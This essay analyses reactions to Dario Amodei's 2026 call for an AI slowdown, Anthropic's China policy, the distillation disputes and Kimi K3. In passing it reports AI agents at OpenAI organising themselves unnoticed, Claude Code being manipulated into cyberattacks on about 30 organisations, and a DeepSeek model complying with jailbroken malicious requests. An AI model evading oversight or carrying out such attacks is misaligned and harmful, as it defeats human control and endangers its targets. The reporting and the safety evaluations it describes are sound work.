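By the end of August, two weeks before the essay, the criticism had extended to Anthropic itself. Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a commentary account run by China's state broadcaster, presented the company's ideals as a cover for power and profit. It asked how a company convinced that it was saving humanity had become a byword for "overreach, surveillance, and hegemony", and contrasted Amodei's hopes for AI with the company's preparations to sell shares and with American worries about monopoly. It also recalled that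 China's industry ministry had publicly named Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as a security risk. The ministry said the tool could send information about users' location and identity to remote servers without their consent.

The newspaper's writers already had an explanation for American policy and applied it to Amodei within a day, so their claim is weaker evidence about his motives in September. The explanation could still be right, since the July editorial objected to chip controls and Amodei then asked Washington to maintain and tighten them.

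Two earlier reports also show that Stan was wrong to call the Commerce Ministry's statement a reply to Amodei. *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, dates the statement to Wednesday 9 September, three days before the essay. The wording about hegemony nearly matches Stan's quotation, but it refers to US government announcements on distillation. Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), published in the Global Times that night, also describes the statement as a response to an advisory from several US agencies.

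Stan's mistake probably came from the newspaper's report of 14 September, which cites the ministry's earlier statement after a long discussion of Amodei. The ministry accused the US government of suppressing competition out of anxiety, and the newspaper's experts later made a similar accusation against Anthropic and other American companies.

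## Other critics of Amodei's motives and of his language on China

Like the Global Times, the American technology investors Chamath Palihapitiya and David Sacks doubted Amodei's motives. Both attacked the essay within about a day of its publication and accused Anthropic of seeking an advantage for itself, but neither complained that the plan was unfair to China.

### The American charge of regulatory capture

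On the morning of 12 September, Palihapitiya wrote on X that Amodei was arguing for an end to open source and for giving Anthropic "enormous technological and economic power". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath reads Anthropic's AI safety case as a competitive moat play* (2026) reproduces the post. He had expected something like this since 30 August, when he responded to an article by the writer Dwarkesh Patel about AI agents that had organised themselves inside OpenAI without people noticing. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath Palihapitiya warns an OpenAI safety story will be used to shut* (2026), he predicted that people would use the article to argue against open models, on the grounds that if companies can't control their own closed models, letting anyone run an open one must be worse.

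This overlaps with the Global Times' claim that Anthropic wants protection from open-weight competitors, and the newspaper cited him as a Western critic, according to *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026). But his post on the essay doesn't mention China, and he worries about power going to one company rather than to the United States. He also overstates what Amodei asked for. None of the measures against China would ban open-weight models, although a crackdown on distillation would hurt any open-weight developer that relies on it. Speed limits might also be awkward for open models, because evaluators inside a company can't supervise what people do with a model after they download it.

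Sacks left his White House post in March 2026 and now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. He said they were the frontier, so the "easiest way not to build superintelligence" was for them to agree not to build it. But he said they should stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and for an approval process that would override product liability, the rules that make companies pay for harm their products cause.

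Sacks also attacked the embedded evaluators. In a passage that The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes, he wrote that METR, the organisation Amodei had named as an example, was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". If the companies insisted on their own regulatory framework, he would take it as "just another bid for regulatory capture". The objection to METR is a reason to choose evaluators carefully rather than to do without them, since a government could choose ones with no ties to the companies they assess.

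This is almost the same as the newspaper's charge that leading companies want rules that lock in their lead. In July, Sacks had also made an argument similar to the newspaper's charge about competition. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports his argument on the All-In Podcast that calling Chinese open models "tainted" by theft would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source development. He said Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". His examples were the American start-ups Thinking Machines and Cursor, which had both built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Sacks was defending American companies' freedom to use Chinese models, which also suits the Chinese developers who want them used.

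Sacks and the Global Times are on opposite sides over China. According to a column of 13 September by Hu Xijin, the newspaper's former editor, Sacks told Bloomberg that Chinese AI was closing in and that the United States had three to six months to act before it lost its advantage. Hu's reporting on American officials is hostile, but if his account is right, Sacks wants to beat China at least as much as Amodei does. The newspaper also accepts that people could lose control of AI, whereas Sacks told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). The newspaper wants countries to govern AI together, while Sacks would leave it to customers and courts to discipline companies.

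Amodei's essay already partly answers the suggestion that companies should simply slow down. It says that a company that does so alone loses ground to competitors, and that a joint agreement may need the government's help to be legal. Sacks tells the companies to agree among themselves but opposes the legal change that might let them do so safely. He could reply that Anthropic and OpenAI are so far ahead that each could slow down separately. In an interview summarised by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, he called them a duopoly that leads in market share, revenue growth and model abilities. But that reply is hard to reconcile with a Chinese threat only three to six months away.

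Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also treat the antitrust request as a ruse, but they don't share Sacks's confidence in the market. They still want safety talks and set out how to structure them until Washington provides better leadership.

### Hu Xijin's "two birds with one stone"

Hu, a former editor of the Global Times, agrees with the newspaper about China, but not about whether Amodei's fear is genuine. In his column of 13 September, he wrote that Amodei had certainly not woken up to his responsibility towards humanity, but had run into a problem he couldn't solve, because his AI was showing signs of turning against people. He was more generous in his column of 14 September, writing that he respected friends in the technology world who saw the essay as an effort to protect humanity, and that he believed Amodei did want to remove the danger.

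Hu argues that Amodei has two problems and hopes to solve both with one proposal, which Hu calls 一箭双雕, the Chinese equivalent of killing two birds with one stone. The first problem is that AI agents are becoming more dangerous at least as fast as they become more useful. Hu says that nearly everyone he knows who uses OpenClaw, an AI agent, runs it on a separate computer for fear that it will steal their passwords. The second problem is that Chinese companies offer models that are nearly as good and much cheaper. In Hu's view, Amodei can't restrain those companies himself in an open market, so he needs to turn to geopolitics and persuade the US government to restrain them.

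Hu therefore accepts the charges about containment and competition but rejects the idea that safety is only a cover. This view is easier to reconcile with the essay, which openly calls for both safety measures and restrictions on China. His claim about competition is still an inference, because Amodei said openly that he wanted to widen the American lead but didn't say that he wanted to stop customers from buying cheap Chinese models.

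Hu also argues that AI still operates within geopolitics, rather than the other way round, so people should ask how Washington might use a slowdown, whatever Amodei's motives, commercial or otherwise. Amodei controls neither the export rules nor the terms of any talks, so a government could adopt his restrictions on China and ignore his limits on American companies. The result would look much like the plan the Global Times described.

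Hu is less persuasive about the word "pacing". In his first column he distinguishes 定速 (setting the speed) from 减速 (slowing down), and suggests that America intends to set the pace while others follow. Amodei wants democracies to agree on standards before any global agreement, which gives Hu some support, but the limits would bind American companies first.

Hu also says that after the essay, Western media began to claim that Chinese open models were more likely to get out of control because users could modify them. Palihapitiya had predicted a similar argument in August. Hu dismisses the claim as nonsense but doesn't name the outlets or explain why modification would add no risk.

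### A separate calculation for each company

Another Chinese commentary looks for different interests behind each American position. Li Yuhua (李煜华, 2026) published *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下"鸿门宴"* on a WeChat account, and the business site Huxiu reposted it on 17 September. Li asks why companies that had fought each other for years suddenly agreed to slow down together, and answers for each in turn:

- **Anthropic** has invested heavily in safety research. If governments and the industry adopt its methods as the standard, that investment pays off many times over and the company becomes a kind of referee. It can't afford a fall in demand for AI, but longer gaps between models would give it more time to earn money from each one.
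- **OpenAI** is under pressure from the cost of its data centres. It can't slow down alone with Anthropic, Google and xAI behind it, which Li calls a prisoner's dilemma: each company would like a rest, but none dares to stop first. A joint slowdown would postpone the next and more expensive round of spending.
- **Elon Musk** owns xAI, which is behind and would gain time to catch up. SpaceX also rents computing power to Anthropic, and his car and robot businesses compete with AI laboratories for chips, electricity and engineers.
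- **Sacks and the venture capitalists** need new companies to invest in. Costly safety rules could shut those companies out before they reach the frontier.

Li shares the newspaper's suspicion of rule-setting but disagrees about whether the companies would slow down. One of the Global Times' experts said that no company would, while Li says several would like to because a slower race is cheaper. If Li is right, the promise of a slowdown is more believable, since companies are more likely to keep promises that save them money. The companies would have these motives even if China had no AI industry.

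Li's method is weak because it can explain almost any position. Li attributes Musk's support for the slowdown to xAI being behind, but if Musk had opposed it, his sales of computing power would have explained that equally well. Li does apply the same suspicion to Sacks, whose attack on Anthropic's self-interest also benefited investors like him.

At the end, Li compares the proposed joint slowdown to a 鸿门宴 (*Hongmen yan*), a banquet in Chinese history at which the host's side planned to kill the guest. Li argues that if the agreement depended on model tests, monitoring of compute and outside verification, existing American standards could become the international ones and limit China's ability to catch up. If China stayed away, Americans could accuse it of refusing responsibility for global safety. Li's argument is more precise than the Global Times' claim that Amodei wants to exclude China,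 because Li explains how an invitation could also put China at a disadvantage. The argument would be much weaker if China helped to write the tests.

Some Chinese criticism had little to do with Amodei's motives. Yin Zhiguang (殷之光), writing in Guancha on 15 September, argued that supporters and opponents of a slowdown both treat technology as an end in itself and forget to ask whom it serves. He thinks people's fears of technology depend on their experience of it. Those who have known it as bombs and drones find stories of murderous machines believable, while Chinese people who associate it with better harvests and rescue work tend to find them exaggerated. But he agrees with the Global Times that the American approach to AI is aimed at monopoly.

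### Whether the language makes cooperation harder

In a letter in The Straits Times of 24 September, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), the freelance policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci accepted Amodei's warning but objected to how he talks about China. He considers it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei has called it "authoritarian", a "grave danger" and "militarily existential". In June, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) had made the related complaint that the company recommended tougher measures instead of dialogue.

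Falcucci worries more about Western countries than about Beijing. He says they are already anxious about AI and every other sector they consider decisive for future dominance, and he doubts that presenting China as an adversary will produce the quick, joint response Amodei wants. According to him, one study found that negative descriptions of an adversary increase public resistance to cooperating with it against a common threat. This is weak evidence because he doesn't name the study or give the size of the effect, and he acknowledges that it examined the public rather than the political leaders who would decide.

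He agrees with the Global Times that Amodei's approach makes cooperation less likely, but makes no accusation about motives. He allows that Amodei may be right about China and that the case for export controls may be sound. He objects to giving the threat so much prominence, which he thinks gains material leverage but reduces political flexibility. The Chinese government, however, objects to the controls as well as the language. An essay that proposed the same restrictions more politely might reassure Western voters more than it reassured Beijing.

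Falcucci would rather start from what both countries stand to lose, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their arms limitation talks. Amodei has sometimes done this himself, as when he suggested a treaty against AI-assisted bioterrorism. His essay also mentions the arms talks, but alongside a plan to widen the American lead.

### Why Anthropic became a villain to Chinese AI workers

ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and politics, provides stronger evidence of the effect on China. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) describes a 13 September post on the personal blog of Liu Shengyu (刘胜与), a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that runs a model's calculations efficiently on chips, and expects AI to match him at this work within six months to a year.

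Liu imagines two possible futures. In one, AI greatly raises everyone's standard of living. In the other, which he names after the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, a few companies control the best AI and most resources, and everyone else has only weak models. He doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to prevent the second. He wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, and gave this fear as a reason for staying at DeepSeek, which releases its models openly.

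Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent, though she thinks Liu probably sees it as a fair reply to Amodei's own accusations against the Chinese system. The post spread widely, and several Chinese outlets, including the state-owned Yicai, covered it sympathetically. Commenters called Anthropic "techno-fascist" and "barely human". DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked Liu to remove it. Online comments are a poor sample of opinion, and attacking an American company is presumably less risky in China than defending one. Still, Zhang observes that these are the Chinese people with the closest contact with American AI researchers.

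Liu's reasoning resembles Amodei's. Each fears that the other's side will end up with too much power and takes that as a reason to keep building AI. Liu writes that if he stopped working, other companies' models would advance anyway, so he has no choice but to join the "cruel arms race". Amodei says that if careful companies didn't build AI, authoritarian powers might control it.

The hostility had been growing for months. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* describes how Chinese media responded when Anthropic accused Chinese companies of distillation. A Guancha column called the accusation hypocritical because Anthropic had itself trained models on internet data without permission. The technology outlet 36Kr suspected Anthropic of using the Chinese threat to help itself in a contract dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic also said it could trace requests to individual researchers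 at Chinese laboratories, which the Guancha column considered an excellent advertisement for open models that people can run themselves.

In explaining the distrust, Zhang also defends Amodei. She believes he sincerely holds that democracy is better than authoritarianism and that AI could bring enormous national power, and that his support for export controls follows from those beliefs. When she explained this reasoning to a Chinese man who had worked around AI for years, he was baffled that there was nothing more to it. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, also treats the company's position as a matter of belief, as its title suggests.

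Political analysts in Beijing, she writes, look for the explanation in company accounts and opinion polls, and tend to expect a coordinated plot. They often miss the strength of Americans' convictions and their quarrels with one another. Chinese technologists had wrongly assumed that they and their American counterparts shared business sense and a hopeful view of technology, and were furious to discover that some Americans saw themselves as fighting a new Cold War.

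If Zhang is right about Amodei, the competition charge is weaker, because Amodei would want the restrictions even if they earned Anthropic nothing, but the containment charge is stronger. A Chinese official would find it harder to bargain with someone who believed that China must not lead than with a businessman protecting his sales.

Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind after less than a year, according to asiabits' *chinese ai star leaves anthropic over china rhetoric*. The China-related reasons he gave were that Anthropic had described the country as an "adversarial nation" and had barred the subsidiaries of Chinese companies from using its models.

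## What Anthropic said and did about China before September 2026

Both of Yao's complaints concern an announcement Anthropic made in September 2025, a year before Amodei asked companies to slow down. Amodei had been arguing for restrictions on China since October 2024, and he continued to do so through the first half of 2026 without asking American companies to slow their progress.

### An alliance of democracies

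Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about the good that powerful AI could do. In a section on geopolitics, he warned that authoritarian governments could use AI to watch and repress their citizens, and he recommended that democracies form a strategic alliance, which he called an "entente". Its members would build a lead in AI by securing their own supply of chips and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. They would use the lead to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported them.

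Some American readers saw what the strategy could mean for China. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Max Tegmark wrote that others privately called it "hegemony" or "crush China". He argued that it was against American security interests. A more sympathetic reviewer wrote in Arena Magazine's *Life Liberty and Superintelligence* that the AI Amodei described might even secure "the long-term hegemony of Western democracies".

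DeepSeek then released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, which came close to American models in some respects at a lower cost and raised doubts about whether chip controls worked. Amodei replied in January 2025, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that the controls had become even more important. He expected AI that was smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and thought that building it would take millions of chips. American companies would certainly have them. If China had them too, the world would be "bipolar", and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If China couldn't get them, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time, and they might make their lead last because AI can help to build better AI.

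Amodei said little in that essay to suggest he feared DeepSeek as a business rival. He called many claims about DeepSeek's threat to American leadership greatly overstated, and judged V3 to be close to American models seven to ten months older. He didn't see the company as an adversary and took no position on reports that it had distilled Western models. He wrote that he wanted to prevent Chinese military dominance but didn't want to deny China the medical and scientific benefits of AI. But he told ChinaTalk in an interview soon afterwards that DeepSeek was perhaps joining the few companies able to train the largest models, and that this concerned him.

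A chief executive has commercial reasons to play down a competitor, so these remarks prove little by themselves. The dates are better evidence, because Amodei proposed keeping chips from adversaries before DeepSeek released either model. DeepSeek's success therefore can't be why he first supported the controls.

### Refusing Chinese customers

Anthropic already kept Claude out of China, but Chinese companies could reach it through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025 Anthropic closed this route to any business more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in a country it doesn't serve. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) justifies the change by saying that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate. It adds that their subsidiaries could use Claude to build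 products for the military, and could use distillation to improve their own models and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and allied countries.

An executive said the policy cost Anthropic revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). A company that cared only about short-term revenue would have kept those customers. But the mention of global competition shows that Anthropic already saw Chinese companies as rivals to American ones, and weakening future rivals could eventually be worth more than the lost sales.

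Three months later, Anthropic asked Congress to consider similar limits for the whole industry. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his written statement to the Senate subcommittee, said the September policy put national security ahead of Anthropic's "near-term profit interest". He made four recommendations:

- The government should keep strict controls on AI chips and resist pressure to sell China Nvidia's H200 or anything similar.
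- The United States and its allies should close gaps in their controls on chipmaking equipment, including parts and servicing.
- Congress and the administration should consider restricting Chinese companies' access to frontier models, and should stop them from renting compute abroad to get round the chip controls.
- Allied countries should agree on voluntary standards for trustworthy AI, starting with testing before release and published results.

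Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, cited a recent attack to support these requests. A group that Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had manipulated Claude Code into attacking about 30 organisations around the world, and the AI had carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself. Chhabra also feared that China would spread surveillance and censorship through its AI, and described the contest as one "between systems of government, not peoples".

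Chhabra introduced the recommendations as a way to "maintain and extend American dominance in AI", and he proposed neither a slowdown nor talks with Beijing. Anthropic had therefore stated this aim to the Senate nine months before the Global Times presented it as the hidden purpose of Amodei's essay.

### Limits on democracies as well

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei again opposed selling chips, chipmaking tools or data centres to the Chinese Communist Party. He compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that an American company had made the casings. China was several years behind in mass-producing advanced chips, and he expected the critical period for building powerful AI to fall within those years.

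Two passages would alarm Chinese officials more than the chip controls. Amodei wanted democracies to use AI in their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also hoped that an alliance of democracies with a dominant position in AI could "contain them". He was referring to autocracies in general, but he had named the party as his greatest concern.

But Amodei also applied some of his argument to his own country and industry. He ranked democratic governments second among the possible abusers of AI and also listed AI companies. He wanted absolute bans on mass surveillance and mass propaganda by democracies against their own people, and great caution over fully autonomous weapons. He was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, except possibly on bioweapons. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the essay "entirely consistent"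 with what Amodei had said before.

### Two scenarios for 2028

On 14 May 2026 Anthropic published *2028*, its most detailed paper on China. The paper estimates that American models were at least several months ahead, and that the United States could extend this lead to 12 to 24 months if it acted quickly. In the paper's favourable scenario for 2028, the United States has secured that longer lead and democracies set the rules for AI. In the unfavourable scenario, the United States has left gaps in its controls, Chinese models are nearly as good, and authoritarian governments help to shape the rules.

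To reach the favourable scenario, Anthropic wanted action against chip smuggling, the use of foreign data centres and gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment. It also suggested Congress clarify that "distillation attacks" are illegal, and supported the Trump administration's efforts to sell American AI abroad.

In the paper, Anthropic argued that the American lead helps safety, because if companies in the two countries were nearly level, each would feel pressure to release models sooner and with fewer checks, and governments might hesitate to regulate them. It also argued that Chinese safety practices were already weaker. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of the previous year. In a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common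 technique for evading safeguards, while American models complied with 8%.

Anthropic supported talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but thought they would go best if the United States had a large lead. In the favourable scenario, that lead gives the United States "significant leverage" to encourage China to cooperate on AI governance and trade. Amodei was less explicit about this in the autumn.

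The paper also supports the competition charge better than the slowdown essay does. In the scenario Anthropic prefers, Chinese AI companies "do not compete for global market share" outside a small group of autocracies. American exports would deny them the footholds they need "to compete on cost and adoption". Anthropic says its concern is the political influence that comes with supplying other countries' AI, but it would also gain from losing those competitors.

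### Jeffrey Ding's objections

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticised the paper in his newsletter ChinAI about two weeks later. He picked out seven assumptions that he thought Anthropic had not supported. The first was that the competition would be decided within a couple of years. He recalled that in January 2025 Amodei had expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and that the date was now 2028. Ding had been hearing since 2017 that such AI was two years away.

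Ding is a little unfair about the date. Anthropic wrote that it expected these systems "to have arrived" by 2028, which is compatible with Amodei's earlier forecast. Ding's objection about how fast AI spreads is stronger. Anthropic claimed that a military could put a new AI capability into use within weeks. Ding studied more than ten earlier technologies and found that they took much longer to change economies and armies. Electricity took decades to transform militaries because organisations had to change how they worked, and its effects came mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He saw early signs of the same problem at OpenAI, where three engineers who built a product entirely with AI-written code spent every Friday for a time cleaning up poor output.

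How soon AI transforms national power matters for policy because the drawbacks of export controls grow over time. The controls may push China to develop its own advanced chips and move its supply chains beyond the reach of later controls. If the transformation comes within two years, these effects will come too late to matter much. If it takes ten years or more, the United States could lose much of its influence over China's chip supply before the decisive period begins. According to an analysis Anthropic cited, Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. This is somewhat reassuring about the next two years, but Ding is worried about the decade after that.

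A reader commented on the post that Ding had not taken seriously the possibility that AI could improve very rapidly, especially if it begins to improve itself. Ding had acknowledged that this could make AI different from earlier technologies, but he didn't explore the idea far. Amodei had answered the general argument in January, while discussing jobs. He agreed that companies adopt technology slowly, but said businesses were adopting AI much faster than any previous technology and that delays "merely buy us time".

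Both could be right about different uses of AI. A model that finds security flaws can be useful almost immediately. Anthropic reported that the makers of the Firefox browser, with access to its Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. But an army that wants to use drones on a large scale still needs factories, supplies and training. A short decisive window is therefore more plausible for cyberattacks than for the overall military balance.

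Ding also doubted that China would overtake the United States even if their models were equally good. Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, and he found that China's military uses civilian technology less efficiently than America's does. He thought the choice between an American and a Chinese future was too simple, because American companies such as Perplexity already offered Chinese models to their customers. He was less dismissive of Anthropic's warning that the party would have had first access to a Chinese equivalent of Mythos, though he found the relevant Chinese rules unclear.

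Last, in an objection that bears directly on Amodei's later plan, Ding was not convinced that a large American lead makes AI safer. He cited research suggesting that, in some conditions, more competing teams can reduce the danger. He welcomed Anthropic's interest in safety talks but said that tighter chip controls would undermine them. He accepted that the controls might still be justified, but wanted Anthropic to admit this drawback.

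### The coalition returns

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei returned to the alliance he had proposed in 2024. Democracies would share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. They would also cooperate on safety rules, defence and the economic effects of AI. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, which included rejecting AI-powered repression. Amodei hoped the whole world would eventually join, but if it didn't, the coalition would be able to "contain and outcompete" the regimes outside it.

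In the same essay, he asked for much stricter regulation of American companies, modelled on aviation safety. Independent assessors would test the largest models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model that failed. He thought even stronger measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, but wrote, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves." Three months later, he asked companies to slow down.

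### The distillation dispute

By 2026 Anthropic had abandoned Amodei's neutral position on distillation. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic accused operators connected with Alibaba of a larger campaign, as Freifeld (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

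| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Date of accusation |
|---|---:|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | June 2026 |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies accused in February, accounted for only about 1% of those exchanges. The Alibaba campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June and used almost 25,000 accounts, averaging about 640,000 exchanges a day.

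Anthropic said it had identified the companies through internet addresses, information attached to the requests and, in some cases, evidence from industry partners. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer step by step, which produces training data for a reasoning model. DeepSeek also asked for "censorship-safe" versions of politically sensitive questions.

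Anthropic treated distillation as a security problem because a copied model would probably lack the original's safeguards and because distillation let Chinese companies make up for the chips they couldn't buy. It added that the rapid progress of Chinese companies didn't prove that export controls had failed, since much of that progress depended on American models. But nobody can tell from the number of exchanges how much of a model's ability came from Claude, and this explanation suited Anthropic, which had long campaigned for the controls.

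Osmonbekov (2026), writing in Fortune, pointed out that existing export controls didn't cover large-scale distillation. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a House committee approved a bill on 22 April that would require the government to assess distillation attacks and list those responsible, and would authorise sanctions. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused actors, mostly based in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that they allegedly used proxy accounts and tricks to get round the models' safeguards. China's Foreign Ministry called the claims "utterly groundless", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026).

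The dispute grew after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and was accused of distilling American models to build it. Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese companies whose covert distillation amounted to theft and to put them on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but also argued that distillation was common in both countries, as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology notes in the introduction to its translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

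In the advisory of 8 September, US security agencies accused six companies, including all four that Anthropic had named. The agencies alleged that the Chinese government knew about the activity, according to China Economic Review's *China warns of retaliation against US AI distillation allegations* (2026). The advisory gives Anthropic's accusations some support, though the agencies may have relied partly on information from Anthropic and other American companies.

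The Commerce Ministry replied the next day that distillation is a neutral technique that helps models learn efficiently. Xinhua also quotes the ministry as saying that some American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. But Anthropic's complaint was about false accounts and the breach of its terms. Distilling an open-weight model with its developer's permission is different from evading a ban to distil Claude.

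The Global Times had settled on its explanation of Anthropic's motives by June. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He said Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba came from anxiety about losing technological hegemony and was meant to hold back China's progress.

### Quarrels with Washington

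Despite Anthropic's support for restrictions on China, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a "supply chain risk" at the end of February 2026, days after the company published its accusations. The government had previously kept that label for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The military needed a six-month transition because it had built Claude into classified systems, and it reportedly used the model in strikes on Iran at the same time.

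In June the government applied the reasoning behind export controls to Anthropic's own models. Two days after the company wrote to the senators about Alibaba, the Commerce Department restricted its newest Mythos and Fable models. Freifeld reports that officials feared military intelligence users in China and other countries of concern could use them. Anthropic responded by switching the models off for customers worldwide, and restored them on 1 July. The restrictions went much further than Chhabra's request in December, when he asked the government to consider keeping frontier models from Chinese companies.

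These disputes make it hard to describe Anthropic as an instrument of American policy. It sometimes wanted a harder line on China than the government did. The Commerce Department had held off putting DeepSeek on its trade blacklist to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, although an interagency committee had judged the company a security risk. But Anthropic may still have wanted Washington's approval. A company in trouble with its own government has a reason to emphasise a shared enemy, as the Chinese outlet 36Kr suspected in February. That might explain the timing or tone of some statements, but not the position itself, which Amodei had held for 16 months before the Pentagon's decision.

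### What changed in September

Amodei's opposition to selling China chips and chipmaking equipment hardly changed between October 2024 and September 2026. Throughout, he wanted democracies to lead in AI, arguing that authoritarian governments with powerful AI would be dangerous. Anthropic added limits on Chinese customers in September 2025 and a campaign against distillation early in 2026. Nearly every measure against China proposed in the slowdown essay was therefore already Anthropic's policy.

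The request to American companies was new. In January Amodei had thought a slowdown impossible, and in June he still wanted to regulate the safety of models without limiting how fast they improved. He had also been doubtful about most cooperation with China, but in September he proposed that governments try to coordinate the pace of AI. Anthropic had wanted a lead over China so that democracies could set the rules and stay safe from attack, and Amodei now also wanted to use part of that lead for safety work.

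This record partly supports the containment charge, because holding back Chinese AI was a long-standing aim. But it also makes the claim that the call to slow AI was a pretext less convincing. Amodei had asked for the same restrictions on openly geopolitical grounds for almost two years, and many American politicians already agreed with him. He didn't need to propose slowing his own company to argue for them, and doing so brought him into conflict with some of the people most likely to support them.

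## How strong Chinese competition was in 2026

Amodei asked for export controls before Chinese models threatened Anthropic's sales, but by September 2026 he could also have had a commercial reason to want the controls. Over the summer, Chinese developers had released models that could do much of Claude's work for less money. Kimi K3 drew the most attention.

### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced K3 on 16 July. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and can take in a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once, according to The Star's *China’s Moonshot unveils AI model, fuelling tech rout* (2026). In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the independent blogger scaling01 calls it by far the largest open-weight model, almost twice the size of DeepSeek-V4. Until Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, outsiders could use K3 only through the company's own service.

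Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. The model beat Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on 30 of them, but beat the newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12. scaling01 points out that the list had no tests of cybersecurity, long documents or serious mathematics.

K3's best independent result was in front-end coding, or building the visible part of a website. The evaluator Arena ranks models on this skill by asking people which result they prefer. K3 scored 1,679 and Fable 5 scored 1,631, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. If the scores work like chess ratings, people would prefer K3's work to Fable 5's about 57% of the time. K3 was the first Chinese model to lead this ranking.

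K3 did much worse in some of the areas that Moonshot left out. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, it scored about 39%, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models scored close to 90%. British and American government testers also had K3 attack a simulated company network, a task with 32 steps. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

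On Friday 17 July, the day after the announcement, the Nasdaq 100 index of large technology companies fell 1.5%. Shares in two of Moonshot's Chinese rivals, Zhipu and MiniMax, fell 28% and 16%. The legal scholar Zheng Ge (郑戈) said in an interview on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *4700亿美元蒸发后，美国终于暴露封杀中国AI的真实算盘* (2026), that American AI shares had lost about $470 billion in three days and that an index of chip companies had fallen nearly 10% in a week.

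Zheng blames K3 for the fall. He argues that if anyone can download a model that is close to the frontier, investors have less reason to believe that companies can keep charging high prices for closed models. But The Star describes a wider sell-off in Asian technology shares, when investors already worried that the AI rally had gone too far. Zheng himself says that Goldman Sachs called the American fall a "deleveraging event" (去杠杆事件), which suggests that investors were also selling to reduce their debts.

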